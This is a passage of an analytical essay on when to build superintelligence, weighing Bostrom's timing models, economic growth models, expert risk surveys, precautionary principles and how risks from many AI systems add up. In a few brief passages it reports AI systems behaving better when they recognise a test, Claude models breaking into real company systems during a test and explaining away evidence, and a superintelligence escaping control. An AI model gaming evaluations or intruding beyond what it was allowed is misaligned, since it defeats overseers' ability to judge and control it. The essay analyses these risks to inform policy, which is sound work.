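In the models so far, people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops this assumption in another model, where the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a safety test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system fails the test with a probability equal to the risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

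Even a crude test like this is informative at first. Before any tests, the average estimate of the risk is 50%. One pass lowers it to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%, ignoring any safety progress between tests. Several passes in a row rule out the worst systems, but they aren't enough to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

With tests, people need a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, rather than a date fixed in advance. In the scenario with the pause described above, they wait an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk is really 1% and 8.9 years if it is really 99%.

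Tests can lead to more caution or less. In one scenario, they delay the average launch from 1.5 years to 3.0 and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they bring the launch forward by about two years and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people no longer have to treat every system as if it might be one of the worst. The value of the outcome improves in both cases, but by less than 4% in every scenario.

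Bostrom's model assumes that a system doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. A real system might recognise a test and behave better during it, which would make passing much weaker evidence of safety. A test can also be dangerous in itself, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models showed, whereas a failed test in Bostrom's model only causes delay.

### Is this what existing people want?

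The paper shocked some of Bostrom's admirers, because he had done as much as anyone to make existential risk a serious subject. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer complaints that the advice is reckless by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for which view he chose to work out first, since policymakers may act on the paper before he works out the other one.

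In the online debate about the paper, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that studying the parts separately helps. Philosophers often do this, and the paper's abstract states the restriction. But the parts people will remember, the comparison with surgery and the advice about harbours, don't mention it.

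A deeper objection is that the paper counts only how long existing people live and how good their lives are, while many of them also want their children to live, their projects to continue and humanity to survive. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

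Bostrom does discuss concern for other people, but he thinks it roughly cancels out. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. That may be right about relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish that there should be people in 2200, and no matching wish favors an earlier launch.

Bostrom's defenders and critics disagree about how strong that wish is. His defenders point to falling birth rates and feeble action on climate change as signs that most people care mainly about the living. His critics point out that governments plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries. Birth rates are weak evidence here, because a couple can decide against a third child and still not want everyone to stop having children.

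Even a moderate concern for the future changes the answer. Suppose someone thinks that losing humanity's future would be ten times as bad as losing the long lives that people now alive might have. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, then with realistic death rates that person should wait more than 25 years, until the risk is close to 1%. Many people who have never heard of population ethics would probably accept a weight of ten.

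The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. A badly designed superintelligence, or one that obeyed a cruel ruler, might keep people alive in misery. Any real chance of that lowers the acceptable risk, even for the most selfish person.

Some critics ask why medicine needs superintelligence at all. Bostrom considers what would happen if other research lowered death rates first. In the scenario where the system exists today with a 50% risk, lowering them to the level he expects from superintelligence would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Even before the treatments arrived, he says, a wait of 50 years might make sense if people were confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, since most of them would live to see the launch.

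He treats this as a variation on his main case, but it deserves more attention. Narrow AI systems already help to design drugs, and each year of life they add reduces what people lose by waiting for safer general systems. Someone who wants to save existing people could therefore reasonably spend heavily on ageing research and delay superintelligence.

### Ten million years

On the impersonal view, Bostrom once reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that reducing existential risk matters more than settling other star systems sooner. Settling them would allow an enormous number of people to live, and every year of delay wastes energy that could have supported some of those lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future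 could last a billion years, ten million years is 1% of it, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten million years.

A one-point reduction in AI risk is worth a delay of ten million years only if waiting is safe. Suppose that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers give humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that superintelligence would end those dangers. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of extinction risk, so a one-point reduction in AI risk would be worth a delay of only about ten years.

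Damon Binder turned this trade-off into a simple rule in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the background risk. If the chance of success is 90% and another year of work would raise it to 91%, it grows by about 1.1%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, it's clearly worth waiting. When another year would make the chance of success grow by only 0.1%, it's time to launch.

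Under this rule, as in Bostrom's own timing model, people wait until another year's gain in safety no longer makes up for that year's losses. Binder counts as a loss the chance that humanity goes extinct for some other reason, perhaps 0.1% a year, while Bostrom counts the chance that a given person dies, which he puts at 2.5% a year. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the time to launch under Binder's rule is when it reaches about 0.9%, compared with nearly 19% in Bostrom's model. Starting from a 20% risk, that means waiting 29 years instead of eight months.

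Most of the disagreement about timing comes from this one number. People who agree about AI, medicine and the speed of safety research can still differ by decades, because each ordinary death is a reason to hurry on a person-affecting view but matters very little beside the survival of humanity on an impersonal one. Both views have implications that are hard to accept. A strict impersonal view implies that we should let billions of living people die of old age if waiting reduces the risk by a fraction of a percentage point. A strict person-affecting view implies that the end of humanity would be bad only for the people alive at the time.

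### Waiting when the prize is wealth

In the growth models that follow Jones, waiting means losing money rather than lives. Houlden's extension tests a six-month pause before using an AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause cuts the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. It makes people better off only if they still value extra wealth highly when rich and either discount the future little or get the larger reduction in risk. Its effect on the value of the future ranges from a gain of 3.27% to a loss of about 0.4%.

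In this model, pausing to lower the AI's yearly risk helps people less if they gain little from extra wealth, because they would run the AI for only a short time anyway.

Houlden also worked out how long a pause should last if the yearly risk keeps falling while the AI is off. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which reduced the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%, but in many cases the best choice was not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly selected choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is best in more cases. The original table therefore understates the case for a pause and is not reliable evidence against one.

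### Waiting to learn

People may also wait because they don't know whether the technology is dangerous and expect to find out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. They assume a 20% chance that the new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes after an average of 20 years, and half of the industries that have switched can't switch back. These industries then suffer damage worth between one and five times their output.

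Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that one is still to come. That chance falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years, and to about 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to start with the industries where the least can go wrong and add the others as confidence grows. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, only about 3% of industries should have switched after 20 years, and full adoption should take about 40.

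Acemoglu and Lensman argue that the faster a technology improves, the more slowly we should adopt it. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. This holds only if the damage is large. If an industry would still produce more than it destroyed after a disaster, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

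This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's reasoning, in which a bigger prize is usually a reason to hurry. The two differ because nobody dies while waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If a richer economy arrives 60 years late, people or their children still benefit from it, but a person with cancer can't wait that long for a cure. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice therefore suits AI in banking or schools better than AI in medicine.

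Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology. Gans (2024) shows that this assumption is crucial. If harms come to light only through use, slow adoption also slows learning, and it may be better to adopt quickly, find the problems and fix them. This argument is strongest when adoption is easy to reverse. A school that finds its pupils learning less with a chatbot can usually stop using it, although Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that even this would be easy.

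Nobody can learn from extinction after it happens, and a decade without disaster from weaker systems may reveal little about a much stronger one. People can learn from smaller failures and from testing a powerful system before its release. This is the best argument for Bostrom's pause at the end, provided the system stays contained during testing.

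## What should be done when nobody knows the probabilities?

Estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century range from about one in a thousand to one in five, and some are higher. The risk cutoffs in the economic models fall inside that range, so the same model can support going ahead or stopping, depending on the estimate used. Some precautions are still sensible across most of that range because they sacrifice little. Justifying a ban that lasts for decades requires either a high estimate of the risk or a special rule for disasters, and such rules are less reliable than they look.

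### From 0.12% to 20%

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, forecasters and the public in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. One question was about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In 2030, AI is no more than a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work in the rapid one.

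For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered in three rounds, reading one another's anonymous reasons and revising their answers. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the figure was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, and one bad hurricane can do that much damage. The other survey's threshold was about 800 million deaths, which helps explain why its median expert gave only a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress.

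Experts also disagree widely about the chance of existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people with opposing views who worked on the question together. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars.

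The most frequently quoted survey, from 2023, asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is so much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. Changing the wording of the question made little difference, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, but answers vary widely between groups. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began.

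*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the 2023 question. The models learned from what people have written, so their answers probably reflect human opinion rather than provide new evidence.

People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI mostly share the same values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI to break down guests' arguments on a popular technology podcast. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both think extinction is unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. In principle, evidence could settle both questions, though it may arrive too late to be useful.

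### Can anyone justify a number?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should ignore all of these figures. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the two. There is no comparable theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

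A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates the probability of very unlikely events. They calculate that under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better.

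That figure overstates the difficulty, because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions about events with a chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble the end of humanity. Extrapolating from the deaths that AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this would probably give a tiny number, which would describe today's systems instead of the ones people worry about.

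Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probability estimates are weak, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath their essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways": if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for most policies, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

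Uncertainty can make the risk more important. Suppose someone is unsure whether the worried group or the sceptics are right, and gives the sceptics nine times as much weight. The average estimate is then 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the view they think is probably wrong. This reasoning is easy to abuse, since anyone could raise the average by announcing a frightening number. The worried group has to justify its one-tenth weight with arguments, and people who find the arguments worthless can reasonably give it less.

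In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended probabilities on different grounds, saying that they let people see who consistently predicts AI progress correctly. Somebody has now tried using them for this purpose.

### Who has been right so far

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so within two years of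 the survey.

Superforecasters, who give the lowest estimates of the danger, were therefore also the worst at predicting how fast AI would improve. If their estimates are low partly because they expected weak systems, we should trust those estimates less. Their error also makes the 10% figure for rapid progress more relevant than the 2% for slow progress, although AI is still a long way from doing all physical work.

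I don't think the scores justify simply adopting the worried group's 20%. The forecasts that Todd scored were about capability and revenue, and someone can predict a system's capability correctly but be wrong about what it will do. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, so large gains in ability haven't always had large consequences. Company leaders also have products to sell, which may make them good at predicting progress but poor judges of danger. The errors were not universal, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were close for most of the tests it tracked that year. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

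Some people who work closely with the models have become more worried. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at Anthropic, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how quickly that skill fades on unusual questions as an open problem. Human extinction is a very unusual question, so AI forecasts of it may be less reliable.

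### From Rio to Wingspread

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992, contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out a bad argument for doing nothing but doesn't specify how much to do. Almost everyone can accept it, including people who think the danger from AI is exaggerated.

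In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect. It also drops the condition that measures be cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on the people who propose the activity.

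For superintelligence, that burden would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove such a system safe. Yampolskiy thinks nobody ever will, and compares permanent control of it to a perpetual motion machine.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option. Strict approval rules for medicines protect some patients from side effects but leave others to die while they wait. A principle that forbids any action that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both approving a medicine quickly and holding it back. It likewise forbids both building advanced AI and banning it, because a ban threatens people whom AI might have cured or saved from a pandemic.

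Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they can easily picture a new machine causing harm, but they overlook the patients who would have lived if a better drug had existed.

Governments can't count only the harms that people cause and ignore those they fail to prevent, because they are responsible for public health as well as for restraining dangerous companies. They have to consider deaths from disease even though many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die, and even though a company that builds a lethal machine seems more to blame than one that never invents a cure.

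### The best worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to this kind of objection in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by narrowing the principle. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody could follow maximin all the time, since the worst case of crossing a road is death. Following John Rawls, Gardiner would use it only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that far-fetched scenarios don't trigger the rule.

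There are no reliable probabilities for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, but their argument that forecasts are unreliable helps Gardiner, because worse forecasts strengthen the case for a rule that doesn't need them. A critic could say that even poor estimates contain some information, and that ignoring them wastes it.

Nearly everyone would consider human extinction unacceptable, but whether it is realistic is harder to say. AI models have already broken into real companies while carrying out a test, which a sceptic in 2016 might have dismissed as science fiction. Extinction would take many more steps, each of them open to dispute. But a fair number of specialists put its probability at several percent, which is probably high enough to call it realistic, even if it is not likely.

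Gardiner's conditions support giving up superintelligence if it brings only knowledge and wealth. Most people could do without getting new theorems sooner, and in Jones's model with γ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. But the conditions don't clearly support giving it up if it is the only way to cure most diseases, because someone with cancer cares enormously about a cure and giving up superintelligence wouldn't guarantee one. If narrow AI could find most of the cures, giving up superintelligence would guarantee more, and the case for caution would be much stronger.

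### A worked example, and a pandemic

The earlier example, where safe AI raises the value of the world from 100 to 125 and dangerous AI reduces it to 0, illustrates the difference between maximin and expected value.

| Choice | AI would be dangerous | AI would be safe | Expected value at 10% risk | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 0 | 125 | 112.5 | 0 |
| Refrain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

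On expected value, people should develop the AI at any risk below 20%. Under maximin, they should refrain at any risk above zero, even if the gain from safe AI were 125 million instead of 25 million.

Now suppose that an engineered pandemic might kill everyone, and that safe AI would prevent it. With a 1% chance of the pandemic, the expected value of refraining falls from 100 to 99, and the cutoff for AI risk rises only from 20% to 20.8%, so the expected-value recommendation hardly changes. Maximin, however, no longer favors refraining, because the worst case of refraining is now also 0 and the two options tie. They would tie even if the chance of the pandemic were one in a billion.

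Small changes to the story can then change which option maximin favours. If the pandemic would leave a few survivors, refraining again has the better worst case. If it would leave people in misery worse than extinction, maximin favours developing the AI even at a 99% risk of killing everyone. Gardiner could dismiss a one-in-a-billion pandemic as unrealistic, but that requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities, and maximin was supposed to work without one.

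When both options could end in disaster, a more sensible cautious rule is to pick the one where disaster is less likely. That requires only a ranking, not exact numbers, and the 2026 survey suggests that disaster is less likely with slow progress. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. AI accounts for 10 points of that, leaving about 5 for everything else. With slow progress, AI accounts for 2 points, roughly 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5. Subtracting medians like this is crude, and these catastrophes mostly fall short of extinction. But if the experts expected powerful AI to prevent many other disasters, the risk from other causes should be smaller with rapid progress, and it is about the same.

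### Ruin

In 2014, Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, and four colleagues gave a different argument for precaution, based on the risk of ruin. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses $100 can win it back, but one who loses everything can't place another bet. If each bet carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving a hundred bets is only about 37%. Anyone who keeps betting at that risk will eventually be ruined and unable to collect any more winnings, however high they are on average.

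Taleb and colleagues apply a strict rule only when harm could spread everywhere and be impossible to undo. They don't apply it to nuclear power stations, whose accidents stay fairly local. By this test, an AI-designed drug for lung disease calls for ordinary caution, since a bad drug harms the people who take it and doctors can withdraw it. A superintelligence that escapes control is almost exactly the kind of ruin the rule is meant to prevent.

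The arithmetic shows that people can't go on taking the same risk forever, but it doesn't rule out taking a risk once. If the first system carries a 1% risk and each later one half as much as the one before, the total stays below 2% however many systems people build. And if superintelligence would end other existential risks, refusing to build it also means taking those risks repeatedly.

How bad that alternative is depends on the other dangers. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If nature had posed even a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, our survival would have been almost impossible, so the natural risk is probably far smaller. Engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons are too recent for our survival so far to offer the same reassurance.

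*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) uses the long record of survival as evidence against intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have lasted some 450 million years without general intelligence, whereas humans have already invented several ways to destroy themselves. Klotz concludes that even an AI with good goals might be dangerous, and that its makers have a duty to be cautious. The comparison is a little unfair, because horseshoe crabs are famous for surviving and most lineages without general intelligence are extinct. Still, the point about self-made dangers applies directly to AI.

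The hardest step is deciding which risks could lead to ruin. Taleb and colleagues counted genetically modified crops among them, and most scientists who study the crops disagree. A rule that ignores benefits whenever ruin is possible gives enormous power to whoever decides which risks count.

### An infinite price

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change with what he called a "dismal theorem" (2009). The theorem depends on fat tails, which means that the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. He argued that tails are naturally fat when people have little data, because they are also unsure how uncertain to be.

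Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1-in-1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth. With γ = 2, an extra dollar in those worlds is worth 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 times as much as it is today. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 1, 10 and 100. If this pattern continues for even worse outcomes, the expected value of a dollar saved for the future has no limit. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up almost everything today to protect against the worst cases.

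William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result needs special assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either fails, the infinity disappears. Nordhaus also thought the theorem conflicts with how people behave, because it implies that society would pay almost any amount to remove a tiny risk of total ruin, whereas governments spend only modestly on looking for asteroids.

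Nordhaus seems to me to have the better argument about extinction. In Jones's model, death has a utility of zero, so extinction is a very large but finite loss, and a small enough chance of it is worth accepting. The infinite loss comes from worlds where people survive in extreme poverty. With γ = 2, life on less than a seventh of today's consumption counts as worse than death. Weitzman knew that putting a finite value on survival makes the loss finite, but he replied that the answer then depends heavily on the value chosen. That point still holds, and it applies to AI as much as to the climate.

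Narayanan and Kapoor complain that infinities also appear when people count every life that might ever exist. The argument then resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

### Calls for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban mainly because they believe that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, not as a precaution under uncertainty. Someone who shares that belief can justify a ban by expected value alone, since no plausible benefit outweighs near-certain extinction, but the argument weakens if extinction is less certain than they claim.

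Supporting a public statement from October 2025 requires much less confidence. Tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Much like the Wingspread statement, this puts the burden of proof on developers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, which is a weaker demand than a prohibition.

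*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) describes what a prohibition might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition to limit how much computing anyone could use to train an AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI that is considered safe.

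The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict measures against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. They also note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful abilities, hurt the industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. The greatest harm would probably be medical. If advanced AI would have prevented even a tenth of all deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to about 62 million more deaths, though far fewer if narrow systems could prevent them too.

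Enforcement would also get harder with time. Better algorithms allow developers to do more with the same computing power, so a model trained at the legal limit in 2035 could be much stronger than one trained at that limit today. The agreement would therefore also ban some kinds of research, and inspectors would have to look for that research, which is easier to hide than warehouses full of chips. A country that stopped alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

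### Preparing for failure

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible, so people don't have to agree about superintelligence to adopt them. One approach is to make society better able to withstand and recover from accidents and attacks. For example, hospitals can keep paper procedures for when their computers fail, companies can replace old encryption keys, and laboratories can check orders for dangerous DNA.

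Resilience suits the harms people most expect. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, problems that backups and repairs can limit. Practical safeguards should help with bigger disasters too. Without new measures, Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks. With them, only five risks were above 10%, though all 24 were still above 5%.

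It is hard to prepare for harms that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurers estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to calculate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Doing this for AI could show which power grids and payment systems need attention first, though it wouldn't produce a trustworthy probability of extinction.

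Resilience helps with most catastrophes, such as blackouts, but is a poor answer to the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. A society cannot recover from its own extinction, and a system much cleverer than its opponents could presumably attack the backups as well.

### A pause, a treaty or a permanent ban

The best precaution depends on how high the risk is. In the same example, suppose a short pause loses 1 unit of value and halves the risk, while a treaty that delays AI for decades loses 10 units and removes 90% of the risk. Building immediately is best if the risk is below 1.6%, a short pause is best between 1.6% and 18%, and the treaty is best above 18%. A permanent ban is never best here, because waiting makes the AI so much safer.

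I made up the costs, so the exact boundaries mean little. But people don't need a precise probability to choose the pause, since it is the best option at 2%, 5% and 10%. Those who believe the sceptics' 0.12% would still build immediately, and those who believe the worried group's 20% would sign the treaty. The choice also depends on how much risk the pause removes. If it removed only a tenth, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 8%, and many of the experts would have reason to oppose it.

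## Should the risks be judged together or one at a time?

Judging AI systems one at a time works for harms that people can undo, but for extinction it works only if somebody keeps a running total of risks and benefits and tests each new system against that total. In practice the risk comes from many separate decisions, although the choice between a pause and a treaty seemed to depend on a single figure for it. Companies build one model after another, and regulators review a medical system one year and a hacking tool the next.

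### The two cases

One argument for judging the risks separately is that they are so different. A drug-design system might produce a toxic compound, a hacking agent might shut down a hospital, and a music generator might cost composers their income. A single verdict on all of them would be too strict for some and too lenient for others, and it would have to cover systems that nobody has designed yet. If people judge each system as it arrives, they can use what they learned from earlier ones. They can also reject a harmful system without giving up a useful one. A government that banned all AI because Astra can break into networks would lose AlphaFold too.

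The case for judging the risks together is that people live with all the systems at once. Every system that could cause human extinction adds to the same danger, so a series of choices that each seem prudent can add up to a risk nobody would have accepted. Benefits also overlap, because a second cure for a disease is worth little to patients already cured by the first.

Risks can also interact. Suppose one system is very good at finding flaws in software, and another runs power stations. Each alone might carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but together they might carry a 2% risk, because the first could attack the second. Two regulators who each correctly assessed one system would approve both, despite the combined risk.

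### How small risks add up

If people build fifty systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all fifty is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the total risk is about 39.5%. The total is less than 50% because adding the risks would double-count cases in which more than one system would have caused extinction.

Now suppose all fifty depend on one shared unknown. For example, they might all use the same training method, with a 1% chance that it produces a fatal flaw in every system. Then either all of them fail or none do, and the total risk stays near 1%.

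Suppose 50 AI systems each have a 1% chance of failing. If people can recover from the failures, the expected damage is the same whether the risks are independent or shared, because half a system fails on average either way. But a shared flaw would make all the systems fail together, which may be harder to cope with. If any one failure would cause extinction, the chance of extinction is 1% when the risks are shared and 39.5% when they are independent.

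AI probably falls between these extremes. Developers use similar methods and data, so if one company's safety training fails, its rivals' may too. The four Claude models that broke into real systems, for example, tended to explain away the same kind of evidence. But each system can also go wrong on its own, through a setup error, a thief or a careless user.

A better model for AI therefore includes a shared uncertainty about how dangerous the whole approach is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that systems of this kind are harmless, and a 10% chance that each one carries a 10% risk. Any single system then has a 1% risk, as before, but fifty of them have a total risk of about 10%.

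As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each system that causes no catastrophe lowers the risk expected from the next. After twenty such systems, that risk has dropped from 1% to about 0.13%. This supports going step by step, but only while new systems resemble the old ones, and developers are trying hard to make each generation more capable than the last. Over several generations, AI looks more like a series of partly separate risks, and the total keeps rising.

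### Every step passes and the whole fails

Suppose the world is worth 100, and each of the fifty systems would add 2 if it were the only one. Building any one of them has an expected value of 0.99 × 102, or about 101, so each is worth building when judged separately.

But the benefits overlap, and all fifty together add at most 20. If the risks are independent, the expected value of building them all is at most 0.605 × 120, or about 73. That is more than a quarter below the starting value of 100, even though each decision was good when judged alone.

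The tests were flawed because each compared a world with one system to a world with none, a baseline that was accurate only for the first system built. To see what a better test would do, suppose that each new system adds 90% as much as the one before, so the gains are 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, and their total approaches 20.

| Systems built | Total gain | Total risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
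| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0% | 101.0 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 5.9% | 103.0 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 18.2% | 96.2 |
| 50 | 19.9 | 39.5% | 72.5 |

A step-by-step test with an updated baseline would stop after six systems. By then the world is worth 109.4, and a seventh system would add 1.06. A 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 1.10, so the seventh system fails the test. The expected loss from each new system has grown because people have more to lose, while the gain has almost halved.

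The updated test also does better than accepting or rejecting all fifty together. Given only that choice, people should reject them, which leaves the world at 100 and gives up the 3 units the first six would have added. So this example counts against separate tests with a fixed baseline, but it doesn't show that people should always judge the whole package at once.

### A good part that carries a bad one

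Judging systems as a package can let a bad one through. Suppose a government considers a programme with two parts. One is a drug-design system that adds 20 at a 1% risk. The other is an agent that runs company networks without supervision and adds 1 at a 5% risk.

The whole programme has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.95 × 121, or about 114, so it passes easily. But the drug-design system alone is worth 0.99 × 120, or about 119. Adding the network agent lowers the programme's value by about 5, and the agent passes only because people judge it together with the drug-design system.

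Supporters of AI often list the diseases it might cure, then use that list to defend every AI product. The remedy is to judge each use separately, if the technology allows them to be separated. When one model both designs drugs and runs networks, the two uses can only be judged together.

### Too many proposals

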